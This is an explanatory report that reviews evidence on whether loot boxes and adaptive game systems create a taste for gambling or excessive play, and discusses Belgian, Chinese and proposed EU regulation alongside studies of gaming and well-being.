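In the full model, too, customers gain almost nothing from unique boxes. They gain something from traditional boxes because the risk of duplicates makes each further box less attractive. The seller can also earn significantly more by misstating the odds. *Designing Loot Boxes* presents a more favourable model, in which random boxes can raise total welfare by letting people cheaply get products they would not have bought at the usual price.

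In both models, publishers have good reason to sell loot boxes to people who have no taste for gambling. High sales are therefore weak evidence that buyers have that taste, let alone that loot boxes gave it to them.

### Odds and offers for individual players

There is very little published evidence that publishers set different odds or prices for individual players based on predictions of their behaviour. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues note that companies could personalise how they present a loot box, but their experiment did not test this. They also mention allegations that some publishers give sponsored streamers better odds during promotions. Such a practice would be a kind of advertising and would not require predicting players' behaviour.

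The Japanese puzzle game did vary its offers, but by simple rules that applied to everyone, like a shop's discount for new customers. A player's first box of certain kinds cost three coins instead of five, and the boxes on sale depended on the stage the player had reached. The studies of loot boxes and gambling compare people who spend different amounts. They don't compare people who face personalised odds with people who face ordinary ones, so they can't show whether adaptation makes any difference.

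Players would struggle to detect personalised odds on their own. Someone whose chance of a legendary item was 5% instead of the stated 7.4% would have to open several hundred packs before she could confidently rule out bad luck. Researchers would need the publisher's records, or results pooled from many players.

### Why loot boxes and gambling might go together

If people who buy loot boxes also gamble more, at least three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. They make different predictions about timing and about what would happen without loot boxes.

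| Explanation | What comes first | Effect of removing loot boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Loot boxes create a taste for gambling | Loot boxes | Fewer people start gambling |
| People who already like gambling buy loot boxes | Gambling | Gambling does not fall, and may rise as people switch to it |
| Another trait, such as impulsivity, leads people to both | Whichever is easier to get | Gambling does not fall |

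Only the first explanation involves a change in what people want. The other two could still concern a regulator, since they imply that publishers earn money from people vulnerable to gambling problems.

### Surveys of players

Zendle and Cairns (2018), in *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, surveyed 7,422 adult players. They sorted respondents into four groups, from non-problem gamblers to problem gamblers, using a standard questionnaire about the past year, with questions such as whether people had borrowed money or sold anything to gamble. Problem gamblers spent an average of around $20–40 a month on loot boxes, compared with under $10 for people with no gambling problem.

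The researchers measure the link with eta squared, the share of the variation in spending that goes with a person's gambling group. It runs from 0, when the groups don't differ, to 1, when a person's group predicts their spending exactly. For loot boxes it was 0.054, or about 5% of the variation. For other in-game purchases it was only 0.004, so problem gamblers' greater willingness to spend money in games can't account for most of the link.

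These players had volunteered through Reddit after reading that the survey was about loot boxes and gambling, which may have attracted people with gambling problems or influenced the answers. Zendle and Cairns (2019, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*) therefore surveyed 1,172 players who did not know the study's purpose, and found a link of almost the same strength (0.051). Zendle, Meyer and Over (2019) found a stronger link (0.120) among 16- to 18-year-olds.

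A meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues (2021) combined surveys of this kind and found a correlation of 0.26 between loot-box spending and problem gambling. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.26, people whose loot-box spending is one standard deviation above the mean would score, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean for gambling problems. The square of the correlation is 0.07, so each measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other, close to the figures from the first two surveys.

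Despite a link of this size, most loot box buyers have no gambling problem. The 2018 survey included 5,793 people who had bought a loot box and 104 problem gamblers. Even if all 104 had bought loot boxes, they would make up less than 2% of the buyers.

Unlike some other surveys, *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents* (2026) reports no significant link between opening loot boxes and gambling symptoms after adjusting for other factors. It does report a link between these symptoms and spending on in-game purchases in general. The survey asked only whether adolescents had opened loot boxes, so it grouped someone who had opened one free box with someone who bought them every week.

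Some evidence supports a shared trait. In *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, Close, Spicer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,495 loot-box buyers in the UK and 1,223 players who bought only other items. They measured risky use of loot boxes with statements such as "once I open a loot box, I often feel compelled to open another". Buyers with higher scores tended to be more impulsive and to hold more mistaken beliefs about gambling, such as that they could influence a random result. Impulsivity was not consistently linked to how much they spent. The survey measured everything at one time, so gambling itself could have taught people the mistaken beliefs.

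### Following players over time

To find out whether loot box use or gambling comes first, researchers have followed people who did not gamble at the start. Brooks and Clark (2023) recruited young adults from the UK, North America and Australia. Those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later, while spending on items with known contents did not predict this. González-Cabrera and colleagues (2023) also found that Spanish adolescents who were more involved with loot boxes gambled online more and reported more gambling problems six months later.

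Palmer, Brooks and Clark (2025), in *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes*, repeated the first of these studies with people aged 19 to 25 in British Columbia, Canada. They began with 83 people who said they did not currently gamble. After six months, 54 of them returned, and seven of those 54 had begun gambling.

Seven people in the study started gambling, too few to detect anything but a very strong effect. Each doubling of loot-box spending was associated with 1.31 times the odds of starting to gamble, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.118). The data were compatible with anything from slightly lower odds to more than twice the odds.

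The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior expectation and updates it with new data. They took their prior from the 2023 study. In the combined estimate, the odds were 1.27 times as high for each doubling, which they count as moderate evidence for a link. Judging by the standard errors, more than three-quarters of the information in this estimate came from the earlier study. This is a reasonable way to combine two studies, but it doesn't independently confirm the first.

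The link with later gambling spending was significant even without the prior (*p* = 0.005). Each doubling of loot-box spending was associated with about 36% more spending on gambling over the next six months. But the average gambling spending was too high to have come from the seven new gamblers alone, so other people who said they did not currently gamble must also have reported spending money on it. Some of them may have been occasional gamblers all along, since 35 of the original 83 had gambled before. For them, the study would be comparing heavier and lighter gamblers rather than observing people start to gamble.

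The sample had other problems. The researchers removed about 60% of the respondents for failing checks or giving inconsistent answers, and some of those removed were probably bots. Across the whole sample, including people who already gambled, median spending on loot boxes was $100 among those who dropped out and $50 among those who returned. Losing heavy spenders could have made the link look weaker or stronger, depending on how many of them took up gambling.

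If someone had no interest in gambling when she bought loot boxes, a later gambling habit cannot have caused those purchases. But the order of events doesn't show that the loot boxes caused the gambling. A 17-year-old in British Columbia who enjoys games of chance can buy loot boxes but can't legally enter a casino until she is 19, so she would buy loot boxes first and gamble later even if the boxes had no effect on her. These studies adjusted for other in-game purchases, which accounts for a general readiness to spend money in games but not for an existing taste for chance.

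In a longer study, *Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents*, Geudens, Bradt and colleagues (2026) measured how often pupils used loot boxes, prize wheels and similar features. Those who used them more reported more symptoms of problem gaming a year later, allowing for their symptoms at the start, but there was no such link after two years. Because the outcome was problem gaming, this is evidence about whether an effect lasts, not about whether it carries over to gambling.

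### Experiments

Researchers can rule out existing tastes as the cause by deciding who gets loot boxes. In *No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* (D'Amico, Drummond and colleagues, 2022), 153 people played a matching puzzle for 20 minutes. One group could spend coins earned in the game on boxes containing a random aid, such as the power to destroy a piece. Another group could buy the same aids directly, and a third had no aids. The researchers assigned people to groups in turn as they signed up, not at random.

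Everyone then played a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon earned a token but might burst the balloon and lose the tokens collected from it. The tokens people kept gave them entries in a prize draw, so they had a reason to weigh the risk. The three groups took very similar risks. When the loot box group was compared with the group without rewards, the data were about nine times more likely if loot boxes had no effect on risk-taking than if they increased it. The figure was about 11 times for the comparison with the group that bought aids directly.

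This is good evidence that a short session with loot boxes does not make people noticeably more willing to take risks in the balloon game, but it is much weaker evidence about gambling. Nobody spent real money, and the aids were useless after the 20 minutes. More than half of the participants had bought loot boxes before, so any lasting effect of those purchases would already have been there in all three groups. The balloon game may also have been the wrong measure, because people's scores on it were unrelated to how riskily they used loot boxes in daily life, whereas their scores for gambling problems were related to it.

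*Rare Loot Box Rewards Trigger Larger Arousal and Reward Responses* (Larche, Chini and colleagues, 2019) reports another experiment, which measured the immediate urge to open more boxes. Forty-seven players of the shooting game Overwatch watched videos of 49 boxes being opened and, after each one, rated their urge to open another from 0 to 100. The average rating was 25 after boxes with only the more common items, 33 after better boxes and 44 after the best. Ratings of excitement and pleasure rose in the same order.

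In players' own reports, wanting and liking therefore moved together, with no sign of the urge growing without pleasure. The players were also watching someone else's box, so a good result could excite them without giving them the item. This may be why their urge rose after a rare item, whereas most players of the Japanese puzzle game became less likely to open another box after drawing a strong character. In any case, the urge was for more loot boxes and might have faded within minutes.

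In the newest trial, *A Wise Intervention for Adolescents Who Purchase Loot Boxes (WISEBOx)* (González-Cabrera, Caba-Machado and colleagues, 2026) tested a single school lesson intended to reduce loot-box buying. Pupils reflected on their values and made a personal commitment. All 38 had bought loot boxes in the previous year, but only six reported buying any in the month or so after the lesson. This comparison can't show that the lesson worked, because there was no control group and someone who buys a box twice a year will buy none in most months anyway. The researchers did not measure gambling. They describe the trial as a test of feasibility and call for larger, randomised trials.

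### Whether loot boxes pass the transfer test

Loot boxes would pass the transfer test if they led people to gamble who otherwise would not have. The surveys and follow-up studies fit this explanation, but they fit about as well with an existing taste for chance that draws people to both loot boxes and gambling. The one experiment that controlled exposure found no effect, but the exposure was too brief and too unlike real purchases to settle the question. The evidence so far neither shows nor rules out that loot boxes create a taste for gambling.

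Even if loot boxes were proven to increase later gambling, that would not by itself show that they change players' preferences. They might change players' beliefs. A player who has seen many selected wins might overestimate her chances in a casino, and accurate information might then change her behaviour. Loot boxes can also change players' options, because some players bet with items they have won and so discover gambling sites they would not otherwise have found. To show a change in preferences, researchers would have to find that people who had bought loot boxes still chose to gamble more than other people when everyone had the same access and understood the odds.

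A randomised version of the school lesson could test whether buying fewer loot boxes leads to less gambling, but the lesson might also discourage gambling directly. A publisher could avoid this problem by withdrawing paid loot boxes from randomly chosen adult accounts and selling those players the same items at fixed prices. It would have to ask both groups, including people who had stopped playing, about gambling outside the game. In the two follow-up studies of young adults, about 12% of those who returned had started gambling within six months. The trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 9%.

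## Laws that remove loot boxes or limit play

A government that bans loot boxes or limits playing time comes close to running a removal test on a whole country. Belgium has treated paid loot boxes as illegal gambling since 2018, and China restricts how long children can play. The European Commission now proposes to let adults switch off the features that keep them playing. Each rule also involves a choice about whose preferences count when what a player wants in the moment conflicts with her own considered view, or with the views of her parents or the state.

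### Belgium's ban

In April 2018, Belgium's gambling regulator concluded that the paid loot boxes in Overwatch, FIFA 18 and Counter-Strike: Global Offensive were illegal games of chance. Belgian law applies that term to any game where players stake something and can win or lose, and where luck at least partly affects the outcome. The regulator threatened to have publishers prosecuted if they sold loot boxes without a gambling licence. Some companies complied, including Electronic Arts, which stopped selling the currency used to buy FIFA's card packs in Belgium in early 2019.

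Belgium's ban could have served as a natural experiment if it had removed loot boxes from games. If loot boxes create a taste for gambling, young Belgians who grew up without them would take up gambling less often than similar people in neighbouring countries. For the paper *Breaking Ban* (2023), Leon Xiao, a researcher on loot box law, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 and found that 82 still made money from random rewards. Xiao and colleagues had earlier found 77 in the United Kingdom, which had no ban.

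Weak enforcement makes any effect on gambling much harder to detect. If a complete ban cut the share of would-be buyers who start gambling by 3 percentage points, as in the earlier example, researchers would need about 1,600 would-be buyers in each country to detect the difference. If the ban stopped only one purchaser in ten, the difference would shrink to 0.3 points, and researchers would need about 180,000. Belgium also differs from its neighbours in its gambling laws and advertising, which could easily produce a 0.3-point difference.

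Xiao counted games, not purchases, so loot-box buying may have fallen by more or less than the count suggests. Players may also have moved from games whose publishers obeyed the ban to games whose publishers ignored it. A narrower study might still work. FIFA players in Belgium lost the option to buy packs while players elsewhere kept it, so researchers could compare how the two groups spent their money and time afterwards.

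Belgium's ban on loot boxes overrides the buyer's present wish, even if she is an adult who knows the odds and enjoys opening them. It can still serve the considered wishes of a buyer who would prefer not to be tempted. Norway may follow Belgium's approach. Wagner (2026) reports in *Norwegian Gaming and Foundation Authority Proposes Ways To Classify Lootboxes as Gambling* that Norway's gambling regulator has proposed three ways to change the legal definition of gambling to protect consumers from loot boxes.

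### China's limits on playing time

In November 2019, China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021, the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only. Legal playing time in an ordinary week fell from ten and a half hours to three.

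Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested whether the 2019 rules reduced heavy play, using records of more than seven billion hours of play in China. They defined heavy play as using an account for more than four hours a day on six days of the week. After the rules came in, heavy play on an account was 1.14 times as likely in any given week as before. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change as meaningful, so they did not count this as an increase and reported no credible evidence of a reduction. In a further analysis, they found no sign that the 2021 rules reduced heavy play either.

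The records did not show players' ages, which weakens the result as evidence about children. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If minors made up a similar share of the heavy players in Zendle's data, stopping all of them would have reduced heavy play by only about 6%. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss a change that small, since school terms and new releases also affect how much people play. The measure of heavy play would also miss a child who cut back from 15 hours a week to 10.

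Enforcement was also looser in 2019 than later. Publishers had to check players' identities, but the national verification system was not fully in place until 2021. Tencent's figures suggest that the stricter rules had a large effect. Minors' share of playing time on its games in China fell to 0.7% in September 2021, the first month of the three-hour weekly limit. However, this figure covers only accounts that Tencent had identified as belonging to minors, so it would miss a 14-year-old who kept playing on her grandmother's account.

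Evasion of this kind would be evidence that children still wanted to play, since borrowing an identity card takes trouble. But the heavy-play figures can't show how common evasion was, because they combine children who evaded the rules with adults whom the rules never covered. The null result therefore doesn't establish that demand survived the limits. Most likely, the study's data didn't distinguish children's play from adults' well enough to tell.

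Even if every child obeyed a limit, their hours of play would not show how much they wanted to play. The habit-stock model predicts that the desire to play would weaken but not disappear. In the earlier example, a player settled at ten hours a week. If a law held her to three hours a week for long enough, her habit stock would fall from 10 to 3. When the limit ended, she would at first choose to play 7.2 hours a week, then drift back towards ten.

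China's limit on minors' play ends at 18, so researchers could study what happens when it is lifted. They could compare people who turned 18 after years under the strict rules with people who turned 18 just before those rules began. If the first group played less as adults with the same games available, the limits would probably have weakened a habit or kept one from forming. If both groups played equally, the limits would have reduced play without changing how much people wanted to play. The researchers would need to track people rather than accounts, because those who had borrowed an adult's account as minors would otherwise look like new players.

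### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the old directive predates in-app purchases. One aim of the new law is to reduce the harm that digital practices do to consumers. That aim doesn't depend on whether a game changed what a player wanted, since a company can also do harm by exploiting a weakness the player already had.

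Three articles deal with spending in games:

| Feature | Players under 18 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes, including prize wheels and card packs | Banned | Allowed, with odds shown and a way to switch them off |
| Virtual currency bought with real money | Off unless a parent approves | Allowed |
| Paying to win or to progress | Banned | Allowed |

The rules for minors would apply when a game is directed at them or when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18. Games would also have to show all players the real-money value of anything priced in a paid currency. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) explains that if an item has no direct money value, publishers would have to calculate one without bulk discounts. For example, if 100 coins cost €1 and a bundle of 10,000 costs €80, an item priced at 1,000 coins would show a value of €10, even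 though a player who bought the bundle paid €8 for those coins.

The ban on paying to progress covers payments to get past artificial barriers. The gates in the trial of easier puzzles look like a clear example. If the ban covers them, a publisher could no longer sell minors a way through and would have less reason to include them.

How much adults would learn from the odds depends on how detailed the odds have to be. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would require games to give the chance of getting each item. Petrov, describing the published version, refers to the odds for each type of item. If a type can be as broad as "legendary", players would learn no more than they already do from the odds in Apex Legends. And in the lottery experiments by Cordes and colleagues, correcting people's beliefs did not always reduce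 what they were willing to pay.

### The off switch and adaptive games

Article 17 would let adults turn off addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal is one of the first two EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The other is the EU KIDS Act, a children's online safety law that the Commission proposed two months earlier.

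According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the legal test is whether a company designed a feature to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. The leaked draft refers to "compulsive or excessive use". *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI among the features covered. The newspaper Beijing Business Today describes the last of these as AI that simulates a personal relationship to keep users engaged. Petrov also lists notifications that the player did nothing to trigger.

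These examples do not include adaptive difficulty or engagement-based matchmaking, but the general test might still cover them. Electronic Arts' difficulty system maximises the number of rounds a person plays, and a regulator could cite the engineers' paper as evidence of that purpose. But people can play more without playing compulsively. In the puzzle trial, easier boards added about one round on the first day, which few people would call excessive. A regulator would have a better case against a system that mainly lengthened the sessions of people who were already trying to stop, but proving this would require evidence about individual players.

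It is also unclear what switching such a system off would mean. Autoplay can stop, but a game still needs some level of difficulty and some way to choose opponents. The publisher would need a fallback, such as fixed difficulty or matching by skill, and the engagement system might still match a player who had opted out with others in order to keep them playing. Players would also have to know that the system existed, and Electronic Arts has patented difficulty adjustments that players cannot detect.

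Other parts of the proposal may cover hidden adjustments better. Article 10 would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whether or not an off switch is available. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision. A publisher could therefore break the rules by distorting how long people play, even if the players buy nothing. Courts might have to decide whether a puzzle's difficulty is part of an "interface".

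The Commission could also add to the list of addictive features later without a new law, so it could name adaptive difficulty or matchmaking if evidence of harm emerged. Systems that exploit one person's particular weaknesses would be harder to regulate. The proposal would protect people whose circumstances are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That could cover someone recently bereaved, but it would probably not cover a tired player who finds it hard to stop after a win, which is the sort of weakness a player model can detect.

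### Objections and next steps

Two European trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" in a statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Regulators could use a game's age rating as evidence that it is directed at minors, and one of the trade bodies' main complaints is that this would in practice cover every game rated below 18.

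*Paid Random Items* (Steininger, 2026) reports that the European ratings body PEGI has given games with paid random items a rating of at least 16 since June 2026, and that in October it began raising the ratings of such games already on sale. Petrov points out that if a 16 rating counts as evidence that a game is aimed at minors, the label that warns parents about loot boxes would help bring the game under the ban. Publishers that wanted to keep selling loot boxes to adults would then have a reason to seek an 18 rating. The leaked draft would also treat minors as a significant part of a game's audience once they made up 25% of it.

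Ilkka Paananen, head of the Finnish mobile games company Supercell, says about 95% of its monthly players pay nothing, and argues that making it harder for the others to pay would mean fewer free games for everyone. Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026) also reports his complaint that any euro value for a virtual currency "is a guess", because players buy coins at different prices. The rule on bulk discounts would settle which price to show, though that price would be higher than some players had paid. His point about free games is stronger, since paying players do fund the rest, but its weight depends on whether those players are glad they spent the money.

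Others object to the idea of addictive design itself. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply equally to an engaging book. It also notes that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. That point is less persuasive for games, because the World Health Organization does recognise a gaming disorder, though the diagnosis doesn't establish which features, if any, cause it. The comparison with books is harder to answer. A reader who stays up until 3 a.m. with a novel has also gone on longer than she planned, and whether that harmed her depends largely on what she thinks of it the next day.

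Courts have begun to consider similar claims about social media. Beijing Business Today reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million in the case of a young woman who said that addictive design had hooked her since childhood.

Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. In March 2026, BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* called for a ban on paid loot boxes, pay-to-win features and premium currencies for players of all ages.

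The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which can amend it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, and until then companies don't have to change their games in the EU. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

### Whose choice each rule protects

Under the Digital Fairness Act, parents decide whether minors can use virtual currency, but the legislator decides about loot boxes, so a parent who sees no harm in card packs can't allow them. Ukie, the British games trade body, objects to the blanket restrictions, arguing that parents know their own children. But a parent who has never opened a loot box may not know what she is approving, and the child's friends may all be asking for the same thing.

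A time limit like China's leaves the player some choice, since a child with three hours a week can spend them on the games she likes best. In Kleinberg and his co-authors' model of the impulsive user, the unwanted rounds all come at the end of a session, after the person has had enough, so a time limit cuts off unwanted rounds before wanted ones. But it also stops a player who is still enjoying herself, because it applies whether or not she is playing on impulse.

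An off switch can make that distinction because each player decides which features to keep. A player whose streak bonus mostly leads to impulsive extra rounds could turn it off, while another who enjoys streaks could keep it. But the switch works only if the player's considered choice lasts. If she can turn the bonus back on in a second, she could do so on the same impulse that keeps her playing.

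When Allcott and colleagues gave people a tool for setting binding time limits, most used it, and it cut phone use by 22 minutes a day. TikTok tested a weaker 60-minute limit that teenagers could override by entering a passcode, and their average daily use fell only from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. The groups differ, since Allcott's participants were adult volunteers, but the results fit the idea that a limit has to be hard to undo to work.

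The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and users' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it is a poor guide to what players in general would choose.

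If few players used the switch, publishers could say that players like the features, and campaigners could say that players never found the setting. A publisher could test this by switching the features on for a random half of its adult players and off for the other half, then offering everyone the same clear choice after a week. If most players in both groups chose to have the features on, that would be good evidence that they wanted them. If most players kept whatever setting they had been given, their choices would show very little about what they wanted.

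## Whether players enjoy and endorse the time they spend

Players' use of an off switch would be only indirect evidence of what they want. Researchers have studied more directly whether people enjoy adaptive games and whether playing more makes their lives better or worse. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks whether giving people new wants might be the purpose of games.

### The case for adaptive games

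Most players of free games pay nothing, and anyone who tires of a game can delete it. In the trial of easier puzzles, the system helped people who had nearly stopped playing, and more of them came back the next day. A player who has been failing level 37 for a week has little reason to prefer a game that leaves her stuck. Designers of ordinary games also set the difficulty, but for an imagined average player. A system that measures each player may simply do the same job better.

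If this defence is right, people should enjoy adaptive games at least as much as fixed ones, feel no worse for playing more, and accept the adjustments when they learn about them. Researchers have hardly tested whether players accept the adjustments, but they have studied enjoyment and well-being.

### Enjoyment when the difficulty adapts

In *Adaptation in Digital Games* (2015), Denisova and Cairns tested a very simple adaptation on 42 people. The players had to score 300 points in 90 seconds by shooting zombie toys. The clock ran normally for 20 of them. For the other 22, the game checked their score about every 20 seconds and sped up the clock by a factor of 1.4 if they were doing well, or slowed it by the same factor if they were doing badly. The 90 seconds on their clock lasted between 72 and 108 seconds in real time.

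Players with the adaptive clock averaged 121 on an immersion questionnaire, against 113.5 for the others, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Those who got less time were as immersed as those who got more, so extra playing time can't explain the result. Immersion isn't the same as enjoyment, though, and each person played only one short game.

None of the players reported noticing that the clock changed speed. Denisova and Cairns hid the adjustment because players who knew about it might have resented it, or reported more immersion because they expected to feel it. They explained the experiment only after players had filled in the questionnaire, so the study did not test whether players endorsed the adjustment. Denisova and Cairns warn that people who discover such an adjustment after playing for longer might feel short-changed.

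A larger experiment, with 221 players, found no significant difference in enjoyment or flow among people playing three versions of a game. One version adapted to their performance, another stayed at constant difficulty, and a third got harder however well they did. The third version helps separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of varying the difficulty. People with the adaptive version performed better than the others.

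Another experiment adapted a shooting game to players' emotions. Its 31 participants, 27 of them men, each played five versions for up to three minutes at a time. Two versions kept the difficulty fixed, at a level set by either the researchers or the player. The other three adjusted it to the player's performance, to stress and engagement readings from a brain-activity headset, or to both. On a seven-point scale, average ratings for fun were 4.9 and 5.0 for the fixed versions and 5.1 or 5.2 for the adaptive ones. These differences were not significant, and 31 people are too few to reliably detect differences this small.

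The version based on emotions was much harder than the rest, averaging 5.9 on a seven-level difficulty scale, compared with 4 for the fixed version. Players took about twice as much damage as in the fixed version and found the game more stressful, but they didn't report enjoying it less. Matching difficulty closely to skill may therefore matter less for enjoyment than flow theory suggests. Players' ratings of how different each version felt from the ones before did not differ significantly between versions, so they may barely have noticed the adaptation.

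These experiments modestly support the defence, since none found that adaptation reduced enjoyment and one found more immersion. But the systems they tested tried to provide a suitable challenge, as Hunicke and Chapman's Hamlet did, and the sessions were short. Electronic Arts' method, by contrast, can make a player likely to fail her first attempt because failure leads to more rounds. Players might enjoy that less, or enjoy it at first and tire of it over several months.

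### Play time and well-being

If extra play usually harmed people, those who play more would tend to feel worse. For years, researchers tested this by asking people how much they played, but the answers were inaccurate. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) instead used records from Electronic Arts and Nintendo, matched to surveys of 471 players of Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville and 2,756 players of Animal Crossing: New Horizons. Actual playing time explained only about 15% of the variation in players' estimates.

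People who had played ten more hours over the previous two weeks reported slightly better moods, by 0.10 standard deviations in the first game and 0.06 in the second. This doesn't show that playing improved their moods, because people in a good mood may play more, and people with more money may be happier and better able to afford games. Fewer than 2% of the players the companies invited took part.

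A survey repeated over time can remove some of these differences between people. For *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues surveyed 38,935 players of seven games up to three times, two weeks apart. They tested whether a person who played more than usual in one fortnight felt better or worse than usual in the next. An extra hour a day predicted a rise of about 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of mood and a fall of 0.04 points on an 11-point scale of life satisfaction. Both estimates were compatible with zero. The researchers calculated that the average player would need to play about ten more hours a day to notice a change in mood.

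How people felt about playing predicted their later well-being better than how long they played. Players who were more motivated than usual by interest and enjoyment later reported higher life satisfaction, by 0.18 points for each extra point of motivation on a seven-point scale. Those who felt more outside pressure to play, or played for reasons such as escape, tended to feel worse later, though this estimate was less certain.

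The clearest causal evidence comes from a shortage of consoles in Japan during the coronavirus pandemic. Shops held lotteries for the right to buy a Nintendo Switch or a PlayStation 5, so luck largely decided who could get one. *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (Egami, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses survey responses from 8,192 lottery entrants. Winning the chance to buy a Switch reduced psychological distress by 0.18 standard deviations. For the PlayStation 5, winning reduced distress by 0.08 standard deviations and raised life satisfaction by 0.15.

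Some winners never bought the console, and some losers found one elsewhere, so these figures understate the effect of owning one. The researchers corrected for this with a method called instrumental variables. In its simplest form:

effect of owning = effect of winning / rise in the share who own one

If winning a Switch lottery raised ownership by about 30 percentage points, an effect of 0.18 from winning would mean an effect of 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 from owning, the estimate Egami and colleagues report. Owning a PlayStation 5 reduced distress by 0.12 and raised life satisfaction by 0.23. The calculation assumes that winning affects people only through the console. If winners were pleased to have won, or losers were still annoyed, the calculation would overstate the benefit of owning one.

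An extra hour of play a day improved mental health by an estimated 0.20 standard deviations, though the true figure could be close to zero or twice as large. The benefit was smaller for people who played more than three hours a day. This may help explain why there were clear benefits in the lottery study but almost none in the study of game logs. The lottery gave a new pastime to people who wanted it, when they had few others, while the log study mostly compared more and fewer hours among people who already had the game. A retention system usually adds hours for existing players, so the log study is the closer comparison. Lottery winners also didn't spend more time on smartphone games, so the result is weak evidence about free games on phones.

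Later studies using company records have mostly found similar results to the earlier logs. *Registered Report Evidence Suggests No Relationship Between Objectively Tracked Video Game Playtime* (Ballou, Sewall and colleagues) found no link between playtime and well-being over three months. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) examined 703 American adults' play across 150 Nintendo games. Neither playtime in the last hour nor playtime in the last year predicted well-being. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect, partly because more than half the sample had not played any of these games in the previous two weeks.

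In the same study, people who thought gaming supported other parts of their lives, such as work, friendships and daily routines, reported higher well-being. Each additional point in their rating of this support, on a seven-point scale, was associated with well-being about 0.24 points higher on five-point scales, regardless of how much they played. This rating comes closer to measuring endorsement than anything in a play log. But Ballou and colleagues note that feeling low may make people judge their gaming more harshly.

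### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect of zero is compatible with serious harm to a few people. Suppose that playing more raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations for 95% of players and lowers it by 0.95 for the other 5%. The average change is then:

0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0

In a game with a million players, 50,000 people would be much worse off. A small group like this matters for adaptive games because a publisher's income can depend on very few players, as it did in the Japanese puzzle game with loot boxes.

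The people most at risk may also be missing from the data. In the seven-game study, 60% to 79% of players, depending on the game, dropped out after the first survey. Those who left at some point were younger on average, less satisfied with their lives, and more likely to play because of outside pressure. When Vuorre and colleagues varied their assumptions about how these people would have answered, the estimated effect of playing changed from positive to negative.

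These studies also measured hours of play, not exposure to adaptive systems, so an hour of racing in Gran Turismo counts the same as an hour spent trying to keep a streak alive. Most of the seven games were ones that people usually buy, so their publishers had less reason than a free-to-play company to adjust play to prevent quitting.

Researchers now have better data for finding players who are harmed. In *Open Play*, Ballou, Földes and colleagues released gaming records from about 2,000 people across several platforms, along with 12 weeks of surveys. The surveys covered symptoms of gaming disorder and the harms and benefits that players saw in their gaming. Researchers could use the data to look for people whose well-being falls when they play more. To connect any harm to adaptation, they would also need records of what each game's software was doing to each player, which only publishers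 have.

### Wanting to play more without enjoying it more

Well-being is a broad measure, and a game could strengthen players' desire to play without making their lives noticeably worse. The theory that separates wanting from liking predicts that wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls. A player who still enjoys the game could therefore fit the theory, if their desire to play has grown more than their enjoyment. Robinson and Berridge have corrected critics who thought the theory required people to stop enjoying what they want, and they agree that there is little evidence that people usually enjoy drugs less as addiction develops.

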